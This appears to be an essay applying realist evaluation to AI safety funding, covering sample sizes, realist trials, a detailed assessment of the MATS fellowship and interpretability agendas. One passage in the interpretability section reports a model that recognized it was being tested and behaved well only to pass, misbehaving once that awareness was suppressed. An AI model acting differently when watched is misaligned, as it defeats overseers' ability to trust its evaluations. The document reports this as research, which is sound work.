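Suppose the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone still does alignment research two years later, and about half of the people say yes. Half of the *N* people get a grant and half don't. The estimated effect then has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 1/√*N*. An evaluator who uses the usual 5% significance test, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, needs that effect to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). So for an effect of size *d*:

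*N* = (2.8 / *d*)²

If the grant raises the share from 40% to 60%, *d* is 0.2, and the study needs about 196 people.

A configuration predicts something harder to detect, which is that the effect differs between groups. To see whether a grant does more for people with full-time jobs than for people with research funding, the evaluator has to estimate two effects, each from half the people, and subtract one from the other. That doubles the standard error and so quadruples the sample:

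| What the evaluator wants to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 20 points | 196 |
| A 20-point difference in effect between two equal groups | 784 |
| A 10-point difference in effect between two equal groups | 3,136 |

These figures assume random allocation. A comparison around a cutoff needs more people, because the evaluator also has to allow for applicants' scores.

Few alignment funders could assemble 784 suitable applicants. Fletcher, Jamal and colleagues (2016), in *Realist complex intervention science*, call small samples the major barrier to formally testing configurations within a single study. They recommend that related studies use the same measures so that reviewers can combine the results. They also want evaluators to write down their hypotheses in advance, because anyone who tests enough subgroups will find a difference in one by chance.

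A funder can separate mechanisms with fewer people by varying the resource instead of dividing people by context. Suppose it wants to know whether its grants work by freeing time or by certifying people. For each applicant, it could randomly decide whether to give money and, separately, whether to announce an award publicly. A quarter of applicants would get both, a quarter only the money, a quarter only the public award, and a quarter neither. Because everyone counts in both comparisons, about 196 people would be enough to detect a 20-point effect from each, provided that neither much changes the other's effect. Finding out whether they reinforce each other would again take about 784.

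### Whether a randomized trial can be realist

Experiments of this kind are controversial among realists. Bonell, Fletcher and colleagues (2012), in *Realist randomised controlled trials*, proposed using trials to test configurations in public health. Marchal, Westhorp, Pawson and colleagues (2013), in *Realist RCTs of complex interventions*, called the idea an oxymoron. They argued that trials rest on positivism, which in this debate means treating causes as regular links between observable things, and that nobody had explained how to reconcile this with a realist view. They suggested the name "theory informed RCT" instead.

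Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016) made the case in more detail in *Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, where they criticised a trial of an anti-bullying program in English schools. They said that every mechanism in the trial's plan except "increased commitment of disengaged students" was really an activity. They also objected to the plan to measure something partway through, such as commitment to school, and test statistically whether it accounted for the drop in bullying. In their view, this turns a mechanism into one more variable in a chain and doesn't show how people responded. Finally, they argued that a trial can test only a few simple configurations at a time.

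Bonell, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Realist trials and the testing of context-mechanism-outcome configurations*, replied that randomization is "merely a practical tool to reduce confounding". Confounding means mistaking the effect of some other difference between groups for the effect of the program. They also pointed out that Pawson and Tilley themselves relied on a comparison in the Canadian prison course example. Making a comparison fairer does not seem to make it less realist.

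Schools in the trial's program received a curriculum, an outside facilitator and training in restorative practice, in which staff bring bullies and victims together to talk. Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022) have since reported, in *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?*, that after three years these schools had less bullying than the comparison schools, but not less aggressive behavior. The original theory predicted that poorer students would gain most, because school alienates them more, but they didn't. A first analysis also found no sign that commitment to school had anything to do with the result.

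Interviews then suggested that commitment might matter only in schools with the time and leadership to involve students properly. Melendez-Torres, Warren and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated mediation analyses to assess intervention mechanisms for impacts on victimisation*, tested this with students' sense of belonging. Belonging explained none of the effect across all schools, but it explained part of it in schools that had outstanding leadership, less bullying at the start, or a more inclusive environment. Bullying also fell in other schools, presumably through a different mechanism.

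An evaluator who looked only at averages would have missed this configuration. It still needs confirming, because Warren and colleagues say that many of their analyses were exploratory and not in the original plan. They also concede to their critics that their early papers were wrong to speak of introducing mechanisms into a context, since a program can introduce only resources. Some of the mechanisms that participants expected to matter most had average impact or none, which should worry anyone who relies on interviews alone.

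Randomization helps less with identifying mechanisms than its defenders suggest. It made the comparison between schools fair, but students' sense of belonging was not itself randomly assigned. Students who came to feel that they belonged may have differed from the others in ways that also protected them from bullying. So a trial gives strong evidence on whether a program works and reasonable evidence on whom it works for, but its evidence on mechanisms is open to most of the doubts that apply to any other study. Van Belle and colleagues are right on this point, but it is a reason to add interviews to a trial and hardly a reason to give up the trial.

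Fletcher and colleagues describe an exercise program in Wales that shows how a trial and interviews can work together. Doctors referred patients to exercise classes, and staff were supposed to motivate them with counseling. Staff delivered the counseling poorly, but patients' motivation still seemed to account for the extra exercise. Interviews suggested that the social side of the classes had produced this motivation. Without the interviews, evaluators would probably have credited the counseling. The program helped people at risk of heart disease but not those referred for their mental health.

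### What alignment grantmakers could find out

Alignment funders' reasons for giving money match different rows of the first table. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on risks from advanced AI, makes many small grants to individuals, often to cover a few months of independent research or a move into the field. These grants are mostly meant to work by freeing up people's time. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Its call named 21 research areas, so it was partly an attempt to steer topics. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025, offering grants of up to £1 million, computing resources and advice from its own researchers. It hopes to bring in people from other disciplines, which would also change what they work on.

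The Long-Term Future Fund's public records list each grant with its amount and purpose. A few people have also reviewed how the grants turned out. In 2021, for example, the researcher Nuño Sempere judged how well each of the fund's 2018 and 2019 grants had gone. Donors can use such reviews to check whether grantees did what they promised. The reviews can't show which mechanism the money triggered, because they cover only people who received it, whereas Howell and Bol compared recipients with people who didn't.

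The funders presumably have records of those people too, in the applications they rejected. Each funder could use its records to distinguish between a different pair of rival configurations.

Long-Term Future Fund grants might work by freeing recipients' time or by certifying them to employers and other funders. Freed time should produce results after some months of work, while certification should bring job offers and further grants soon after the announcement. The fund has also let some recipients remain anonymous in its public reports. If certification matters, these recipients should gain less, because nobody else can be impressed by a grant they don't know about. However, anonymous recipients may differ from other grantees in other ways, and some will mention the grant privately.

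For Coefficient Giving, outcome data can help show whether the money or the call itself changed what people worked on. If a computer scientist reads the list of 21 areas, proposes a project in one of them, is rejected and pursues it anyway, the list changed their work at almost no cost to the funder. If most rejected applicants instead return to their old subjects while grantees stay with the new ones, the money mattered. A funder can check this from publicly available papers. The call covered research expenses, such as computing, as well as salaries. A grant that pays only for computing frees little of anyone's time, so if such grants achieve as much as larger ones, the main obstacle was probably the cost of running the experiment.

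For the Alignment Project, the two most likely mechanisms are that a grant lets someone test an idea and that it acts as a government endorsement. A mathematician new to alignment might win over colleagues with a good first result or with the institute's name. If the test explains the outcomes, only grantees whose early work succeeded should attract further funding, whereas if the endorsement does, even those with disappointing results should attract some.

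Small samples will limit all of these analyses, because only very large effects will be reliably detectable. With 60 funded projects and 60 near-miss applicants, a funder could reliably detect an average effect only if it were at least about 26 percentage points, and a difference in effect between two equal-sized subgroups only if it were at least about 51. Funders would do better to pool their data, or to look for patterns that don't depend on small differences in rates, such as the timing of job offers or a change of subject.

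They would also have to find out where rejected applicants got money instead. Fletcher and colleagues describe a nurse home-visiting program that helped young mothers in the United States but showed no benefit in England, possibly because English mothers already had free health and social services. Similarly, if most of the people one alignment funder rejects get a grant from another within a few months, funded and rejected applicants will have similar outcomes however much the money helped.

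At almost no cost, a funder can ask every applicant, before the decision, what they will do if they are rejected. People may exaggerate how badly they need the money, just as University C kept quiet about its paper records for fear of losing a grant. But the funder can check the answers against what rejected applicants went on to do. If they mostly did what they said, whether they had said they would stay in their jobs or do the research anyway, the funder has some reason to believe the same answers from the people it funded.

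## Fellowships: a worked evaluation of an alignment training program

MATS offered places to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection records (2026). The placement rate of earlier alumni can't show whether MATS launches most fellows' careers or selects people who would have had those careers anyway. But an evaluator can list what each explanation predicts and see which predictions have been tested.

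### Five explanations for one placement rate

The explanations below are all hypotheses. A near-miss applicant is someone MATS narrowly rejected.

| Hypothesis | Context | Resource and response | Prediction the others don't make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Good engineers or scientists who have never run a research project | A mentor criticizes their work every week, and they learn to choose better experiments | They beat near-miss applicants on new research tasks, graded by people who don't know who went to MATS |
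| Credential | Capable people whose résumés contain nothing a safety employer recognizes | Employers take the MATS name as a sign of ability | Interview invitations rise once the offer is on the résumé, before the program starts |
| Connections and references | Capable people who know nobody in the field | A mentor who has seen them work vouches for them, or a colleague tells them about a job | Jobs cluster at organizations where the mentor or a cohort member knows someone |
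| Earlier entry | People who have decided to enter the field but expect to need another year or two | A stipend and a start date let them stop waiting | Near-miss applicants catch up at about the time they had said they would be ready |
| Selection only | People who could already get a job in the field | Mentors recognize them, and nothing else changes | Equally strong near-miss applicants do just as well from the start |

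Earlier entry was the hardest explanation to write because entering early is an outcome, which better skills, a respected name or a good reference could each produce. It is a rival explanation only if it has its own mechanism, which here is that people stop waiting. If near-miss applicants later catch up with the fellows, that shows the program saved time, but not how. When they catch up is more informative, provided MATS asked about their plans before rejecting them, so that the two can be compared.

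The table includes "selection only" because the other four configurations have to explain the outcomes better than it does. It isn't strictly a configuration, since under it nothing the program supplies changes what a fellow does.

Different hypotheses may be right for different fellows. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, includes accounts from two alumni. Marius Hobbhahn already had a grant for safety research when he joined in early 2023. He says MATS gave him time to develop an agenda and introduced him to the first members of Apollo Research, which he then founded. Adam Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, at a student retreat, then applied to MATS. He did the program at Redwood and has worked there since. He thinks talking to Shlegeris in a hot tub probably got him the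 job, and that interning at Redwood was also necessary. Kaufman already had the connection before MATS, and the program gave Redwood a chance to watch him work.

Bergal acknowledges cherry-picking these accounts, so they show that a mechanism can operate but not how often it does. Bergal's team also surveyed 329 people in 2023, most of whom worked on catastrophic risks or were likely to, and asked for the four biggest influences on their careers. Six listed MATS, while 82 listed a university group. MATS was very new at the time and the team recruited respondents haphazardly, but the answers fit the idea that people usually decide to enter the field before they reach a program like MATS.

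### What alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two to get 78%, which may be too high, because an independent researcher may have a grant and a plan or may be between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful.

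The missing replies matter more. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news are usually quicker to answer, so the survey probably overstates the share.

Asked how the program had helped them get through hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could recognize. Only 8% said it had not contributed. The modest lead for skills over credentials may partly reflect what fellows can observe, since they can notice that they have learned something but can't see how employers react to "MATS" on a résumé.

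In the survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly on the forum LessWrong, and 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The 78% figure is hard to interpret because it combines both answers, and someone could answer "possibly" while thinking the work would almost certainly have appeared anyway. On timing, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

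Three in ten alumni would have come without a stipend. MATS had already noticed that alumni would accept less, and cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter 2023–24 program. The 30% could reflect selection, as some critics argue, because people keen enough to work unpaid would probably have entered the field anyway. It could also mean that the program was worth a great deal to them. Either way, it suggests that the stipend was not the resource that mattered for these fellows, who presumably came for the mentor and the other fellows. Mentorship accounted for most or a significant part of the program's value for 72% of alumni, and peers did for 82%.

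The complaints are useful because they show fellows responding in opposite ways to the same resource, a community of alignment researchers. One respondent came away feeling out of place in that community and became less involved. Another credited it with keeping them committed to a career in the field. An evaluator would want to know how the two differed before the program started. Perhaps the first measured themselves against their peers, while the second collaborated with them. If so, adding more peers would help fellows who tend to collaborate and put off those who tend to compare themselves with others.

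MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It doesn't appear to have published the results itself, but the unsigned analysis includes them. When alumni named what MATS had done for them, 32 chose increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from a mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from staff. The analysis concludes that connections and a stronger résumé dominate and that alumni name skill less often, but its own table puts skill narrowly first. Résumés, connections and references total 75 mentions, but that is weak support for the conclusion because three options combined will usually get more mentions than one.

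The employment figures are even less reliable. In the most recent cohort covered, 94% of respondents apparently work at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Either the categories overlap or the responses were miscoded. According to the analysis, respondents skew toward engaged and successful alumni, and the survey should be treated as an upper bound on the program's effect. We can reasonably conclude from the two surveys that alumni think skill, résumé and contacts all play a part, but their ranking of the three deserves very little weight.

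Employers rank the program's benefits differently from alumni. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organizations had too few senior people to supervise juniors and couldn't risk a bad hire. Interviewees therefore gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and considered this better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Alumni chose "résumé" more often than "reference", but fellows don't hear what mentors tell hiring managers, so employers are better placed to judge how much references matter. However, Teichman's report is a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts.

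### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

This evidence doesn't directly test "selection only", because both surveys covered only people who got in. A 2026 audit of 17 AI safety training programs, by a professional evaluator new to the field, found that none had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Where programs discussed what would have happened without them, they relied on participants' opinions. Two gave the response rate behind their claims, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

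The audit prompted one program, ML4Good, to publish its impact assessment. ML4Good also plans to follow up with rejected applicants from its next cohort. Coefficient Giving has looked into MATS's impact in detail but has kept the results private.

The evaluator proposed the same near-miss comparison that Bol and colleagues made for the Dutch early-career grants. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure. Public profiles and conference proceedings would supply most of the data, so the evaluator would not need rejected applicants to answer a survey. Programs would need applicants' consent or a legal assessment before using application scores, which they collected for a different purpose. Because most cohorts are small, several programs would have to pool their records.

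The design works only if the order of applicants near the line is close to arbitrary, and there is some evidence that it is. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 essay, describes how an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 people they had met early in those people's careers. The researcher scored how promising each person had seemed at first and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average change was 0.05 points, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people who turned out best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher had to guess their first impressions from memory, which probably pulled the two sets of scores together, so the real noise may be greater.

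The analysis of MATS's selection records found a similar pattern. In three cohorts, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test strongly predicted admission but had almost no relation to those ratings. The rating comparisons cover only admitted fellows, who already resemble each other on paper, so they understate how well an application separates strong candidates from very weak ones. Mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants in the final stage. Applicants near the admission cutoff, though, may well be interchangeable.

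MATS has dozens of small admissions cutoffs rather than a single one. In 2026, a central review cut the field to about 600 people, who then applied to particular mentors' research streams, and each stream ranked its own applicants. Someone who narrowly misses one stream may therefore get into another. An evaluator could compare the last person admitted with the next in line within each stream, leaving out near-miss applicants who got in elsewhere, and then average across streams. Leaving them out would bias the comparison slightly in favor of MATS, because applicants whom several mentors like are probably stronger. The waiting list of about 63 people might provide a cleaner comparison. If some of them get a place because someone ahead of them declined, they should differ from the rest of the list mostly by luck.

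As with the Dutch grants, rejection itself may have effects. The 2023 essay mentions conversations with a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar program rejected them. Other near-miss applicants reapply successfully or join another fellowship. A comparison at MATS therefore measures the difference between getting into MATS and being rejected by it in a field with many other programs. That difference is smaller than the difference between MATS and no program at all.

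### Objections from the programs

Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, says the program emphasizes accelerating people over converting them to the field, because producing a researcher takes a long apprenticeship with scarce mentors. He thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. His claim is that fellows enter the field earlier, which calls for a different measurement. Comparing fellows' progress with that of near-miss applicants at several dates would show how much time the program saves. Kidd also says that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, which strengthens the case for using them as a comparison group.

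A second objection is that mentors are volunteers who choose their fellows and want to work only with the people they pick. This rules out a trial in which MATS assigns fellows by lottery against mentors' wishes, but a study of old records wouldn't interfere with their choices. Even a lottery may be possible on a small scale, since a mentor who can't decide between two applicants loses little by tossing a coin. If 33 mentors did this in each of three cohorts in a year, the trial would include about 200 people, roughly enough to detect an average effect of 20 percentage points. It would also deal with the problem of multiple streams, as long as the applicant who lost the toss didn't get a place with another mentor.

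The objection about exceptional people is harder to answer. Suppose three fellows out of fifteen account for most of a cohort's impact. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth is little help in estimating the program's effect on those three, whom every mentor would have accepted. The usual reply is that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the most difference for applicants near the cutoff. This is plausible for getting a job but less so for founding an organization, which may depend on meeting the right colleague at the right time. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organization.

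A funder would have to study those cases one by one, and the founders' accounts suggest different effects. Hobbhahn told MATS that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founders of Timaeus, another research organization, thought that something like their agenda would probably have appeared anyway and that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. An evaluator could check such claims against drafts, emails and funding applications from before the program. An early sketch of the Timaeus agenda from before its founders arrived would fit their account, and a founding team that first met at MATS would fit Hobbhahn's.

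Finally, screening may be useful in itself. If employers trust MATS to sort through 2,200 applicants, they save time, even if the fellows learn nothing and would all have found jobs anyway. Part of "selection only" would then count as a benefit, though to employers rather than fellows, and an evaluation should measure how long employers take to fill a post and how well the new hire works out. Employers might pay for this screening themselves, and it wouldn't obviously require a 12-week research program.

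Kidd agrees that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by MATS or a grantmaker, and says he would fund one if that weren't a conflict of interest. He doubts that many people have the expertise to do it, because the final aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term, and short-term measures may mislead. He is right that placement doesn't measure safety, but MATS publishes a placement rate, and an evaluator could find out how much of it the program caused without having to measure the risk of catastrophe.

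### An invented cohort

The figures below are made up to show what a near-miss comparison could reveal. They give the percentage of applicants working on alignment at two dates, split by whether the applicants had published research before applying.

| | At 6 months | At 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| **No prior publications** | | |
| Admitted | 60% | 70% |
| Near-miss | 20% | 30% |
| Difference | 40 points | 40 points |
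| **Prior publications** | | |
| Admitted | 75% | 85% |
| Near-miss | 60% | 82% |
| Difference | 15 points | 3 points |

Comparing admitted fellows with near misses suggests favoring applicants without publications. Among applicants with publications, 82% of those turned away are in the field a year and a half later, so the program has mostly brought their entry forward. Among applicants without publications, the gap between admitted fellows and near misses hasn't shrunk, and the program seems to have added people who would otherwise be doing something else. Looking only at admitted fellows would suggest favoring applicants with publications, because they do better at both dates.

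The comparison also allows an estimate of the time saved. Over the 12 months between the two dates, the 40-point difference amounts to 0.40 × 12, or 4.8 months of alignment work for each fellow without publications. For fellows with publications, if the difference falls steadily from 15 points to 3, it averages 9 points and amounts to about 1.1 months. A place given to an applicant without publications therefore adds more than four times as much work in that year. A funder who expects AI to transform research within a few years will value each month more highly, but this raises both values in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change.

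The ratio could still mislead, because it counts every month of work as equal. A fellow with three good papers may do more in one month than a beginner does in five. If 10 of the 40 points in the first group come from near-miss applicants who were discouraged by rejection, the program has added only 30. An evaluator could estimate this effect by asking rejected applicants why they left the field.

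If the effects were as different as 40 points and 3 points, one cohort and about as many near-miss applicants would be enough to tell the two groups apart. Real differences would probably be smaller.

### Telling skill from credential

In the invented example, skill, credential and connections explain the persistent 40 points equally well. People without publications tend to lack all three, so dividing applicants by publication record can't show which one matters. Applicants who lack one but have another would be more informative. A self-taught programmer who has run careful experiments at home but has no credential should gain a lot from the fellowship's name and little from its teaching. A physicist with a famous university on her résumé who has never trained a neural network should gain more from the teaching.

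The most direct way to test skill is to look at people's work. MATS already gives applicants test tasks. It could set a new one a few months after the program, pay both fellows and near-miss applicants to do it, and have outsiders grade the answers without seeing names. If fellows had improved more, they would have learned something. If the answers were equally good but fellows had better jobs, the MATS name or the reference would be the likelier cause of the difference in jobs. The ratings MATS already collects from mentors can't replace this test because they cover only fellows, and the selection analysis found that the separate scores mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor were recording one general impression.

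Employers could help test the credential. One hiring manager could score a set of real applications with every mention of MATS removed, and a second could score the same applications complete. The average difference in scores would show how much the name matters at that stage. Removing every sign of MATS may be difficult, because a paper written with a well-known mentor can reveal that the applicant took part, and removing the paper would also remove evidence of skill.

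Every fellow can put the same credential, "MATS", on a résumé, but mentors' references differ from fellow to fellow. Some of the employers Teichman interviewed put little weight on academic recommendations (one complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant") and wanted a structured evaluation of research taste (the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. MATS could introduce such evaluations for half of its streams, chosen at random, which would change the references but not the teaching. If fellows with strong evaluations then found jobs faster and those with weak ones more slowly, employers would be responding to what mentors wrote.

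Some employers also suggested a four-week trial purely for assessing candidates, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Its value depends almost entirely on the mechanism by which the program gets fellows jobs. Four weeks might do nearly as well as twelve if fellows are hired because someone trustworthy has watched them work, but most of the benefit would be lost if they are hired because they have learned to do research. The short trial might also fail as an assessment, since other employers complained that even three months is too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

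### Contexts that may change

The skill hypothesis depends on mentors having enough time for their fellows. Alumni in the 2024 survey got less from mentors who were very busy or new to mentoring. A program that grows faster than its supply of good mentors should therefore teach each fellow less, but its reputation could keep placement rates steady until employers notice. An evaluator who recorded the hours each mentor spent with each fellow would see the decline earlier. However, busy mentors also tend to be well connected, and their fellows may do well because of those connections.

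Fellowships are also producing more graduates. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the number of newcomers is lower, but still very large for a field with few senior mentors. Żurek also doubts that fellowships in general, especially short or remote ones, match the placement rate of roughly 80% that MATS has reported.

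With so many graduates, a fellow may get a job that a near-miss applicant would otherwise have had, which badly distorts the comparison. Suppose that the applicants without publications in the invented example were split equally between fellows and near-miss applicants, and that 50% of each group would have found work without the program. If the program only moved jobs from near-miss applicants to fellows, the employment rates at 18 months could be 70% for fellows and 30% for near-miss applicants. The evaluator would report an effect of 40 percentage points even though the program had added nobody to the field.

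To detect this, evaluators have to ask employers. A hiring manager who has just hired a fellow could say who the second choice was, how much worse that person was, and whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If the second choice was nearly as good, the placement changed little beyond the fellow's own career. If managers regularly say they would have left the post open, the fellowship is adding researchers.

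Another problem is that skills learned in a safety fellowship are also useful in AI capabilities jobs, meaning work to make systems more powerful, much as the training of ARISE students in Africa was useful to employers in Europe. The 2024 survey reported that 1.4% of alumni, or one person, worked in capabilities. MATS later published a correction listing three alumni of those cohorts who had chosen that category, two of them working on pretraining at Anthropic. Two of the three had answered too late to be included in the statistics. The sample is tiny, but this is consistent with people in capabilities jobs being slower to reply to a safety organization's survey. MATS's later career records show about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities.

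Technical skill should help a fellow get a job in either safety or capabilities, while a reference from a safety researcher should help mostly with safety teams. If the share of alumni in capabilities work rises as AI companies hire, and rises most among the strongest engineers, skill is probably part of what the program supplies. To check this, the evaluator has to record what each person does, not just whether they work at a frontier lab, because the labs employ both kinds of researcher.

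AI systems are taking over some of the work that fellows train for. The employers in Teichman's interviews expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste. But specializing in research taste may not protect fellows from automation either. On a benchmark of paired AI safety research proposals, Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, judged 48% of pairs correctly at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. Human experts judged about 77% correctly, but newer models may already have narrowed the gap.

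The skill hypothesis needs to include AI agents' ability to run experiments as part of its context. If MATS has worked by teaching people to run experiments, fellows' advantage over near-miss applicants should shrink in cohorts that graduate after AI agents can do the same work. If it has worked through references, the advantage should persist or grow, because employers with fewer junior posts will be choosier about whom they trust. Comparing the 2023 and 2026 cohorts, rather than averaging them together, would be a fair test of the two explanations. MATS's autumn 2026 cohort finished on December 4, so its 18-month results will not be available until June 2028.

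## Research agendas: what can and cannot be put in this form

Unlike a fellowship, a research agenda gives people nothing as definite as a stipend or a mentor that an evaluator could ask them about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), for example, sets out the unsolved questions of a whole field for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Nobody applies to an agenda, so there are no fellows to interview and no narrowly rejected applicants to compare them with.

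Interpretability, which looks inside AI models, is still a good agenda to try the method on, because two leading developers have pursued it for years and publicly explained why they changed course. In 2025 Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted a *steering vector*, a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. With that pattern weakened, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

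A research agenda involves a technical claim that a method will reveal or change something in a model, as the steering vector did. It also involves a social claim that researchers will take up the agenda and developers will act on its results, for instance by retraining a model found to misbehave 8% of the time.

### Which claim a realist can test

Realist evaluation suits the social claim because the 8% can change a release only if somebody at Anthropic reads the figure, believes it and decides to act on it, and staff at another company might decide differently. The technical claim doesn't depend on anyone's decision, and researchers test it by running the same model with and without the vector.

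A realist might reply that Pawson and Tilley explain mechanisms using gunpowder, which doesn't reason either. That is fair, and one can write a configuration for a machine. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes performed poorly on long inputs, and designed new ones to handle them. Input length would be the context and missed misuse the outcome.

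Evaluators interview people and compare contrasting cases because they can't send the same person through a program twice, whereas Kramár and colleagues could give the same probe a longer input. When a controlled experiment is this easy, realist evaluation adds little except the habit of asking where a method stops working.

Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case, because its behavior depended on how it interpreted its situation, which resembles a participant's reasoning. One could even treat interpretability as a way of interviewing it. Still, researchers can copy a model and rerun it as often as they like, so experiments remain the better test.

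The evaluator still has to consider the technical claim, because whether a tool works affects whether people use it. Often the only evidence that it works comes from its inventors. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers, two of them on interpretability, and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its central claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but anyone evaluating an agenda should probably budget for a technical reviewer.

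### What interpretability was supposed to achieve

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some are mainly technical, such as the argument that understanding today's models will help predict how later ones behave. Others depend almost entirely on how people act. For example, companies might come to expect one another to inspect a model before deploying it, and regulators might write better rules if they had auditing tools.

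A small discussion group rated all 19, ranking "a force-multiplier on alignment research" first, regulation second to last, and cooperation between developers last. Nanda warns that the ratings were off the cuff, but the group seems to have had more faith in the tools than in what institutions would do with them.

Auditing a finished model depends on both claims. In a comment under Nanda's list, Rohin Shah pointed out that an audit changes nothing if the model is fine. If the model is dangerous and its developer holds it back, another developer may build one just as dangerous. For the audit to help, people must have been unsure about the danger, the findings must convince most of them, and the extra time must make a difference. Shah later added that audits might also reassure competitors, who may be less likely to race a developer they know to be careful. Another commenter doubted that developers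 would take warnings seriously and thought they might train a model until the warning went away.

These comments are closer to a realist program theory than the list is, because they specify who has to respond and how those people might fail to do so.

### Two configurations and their contexts

One hypothesis covers uptake by researchers:

*If researchers can examine a model's internals and need a result within months, and an agenda supplies a tool with working code, then more of them use and extend the tool, because they expect it to answer their questions sooner than a tool of their own would.*

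Another covers adoption by a developer:

*If a developer no longer trusts tests of a model's behavior, and an agenda supplies a way to read the model's internals that is cheap enough to use before the release date, then bad findings lead the developer to fix the model or hold it back, because the people who decide on the release believe the findings.*

The same four features of the situation matter to both, in different ways:

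| Context | Researchers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Outsiders can open only models whose weights are public | Staff can open their own company's models, but outside auditors usually can't |
| Cost | Tools that need a lot of computing exclude small groups | Checking every conversation is affordable only if each check is cheap |
| Deadlines | A fellow may have three months | An audit has to fit between the end of training and the release |
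| Regulation | Little direct effect | Rules that accept tests of behavior remove one reason to look inside |

### Why researchers joined, and why they left

Some recent events fit the configuration for researchers. In 2026 Anthropic published the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Other researchers produced an improved version, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) then built that improvement into a third version during an Anthropic fellowship and released the code. Since the third version came from Anthropic's own program, it is weaker evidence of uptake than the R-lens.

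Sparse autoencoders fit less well. These are small networks that split a model's internal activity into many components, in the hope that a person can name each one. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on them. Nanda and colleagues say they adopted the technique because it might have led to an interpretable account of any activity in a model, and that in the first six months after Anthropic's influential paper they learned little about whether it would. They adopted it before anyone had answered their questions with it, so the mechanism looks more like hope of a breakthrough than a wish to save time.

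They left because of evidence from practical tasks. Before that, the team had long measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity, without knowing how much accuracy was enough. It had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. If people join an agenda because they hope it will work and leave when the evidence goes against it, a funder can't infer much from how many researchers are working on it while it is young.

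In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now practices "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for safety, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on tasks. The team changed course partly out of disappointment, but also because models had begun to show behavior worth studying, such as recognizing when they are being tested. It also took the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years seriously enough to want results in that time.

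*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) presents Anthropic as the main counterexample to this shift. That view has become harder to maintain. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year Anthropic's team has moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic is still investing in interpretability, but with different aims.

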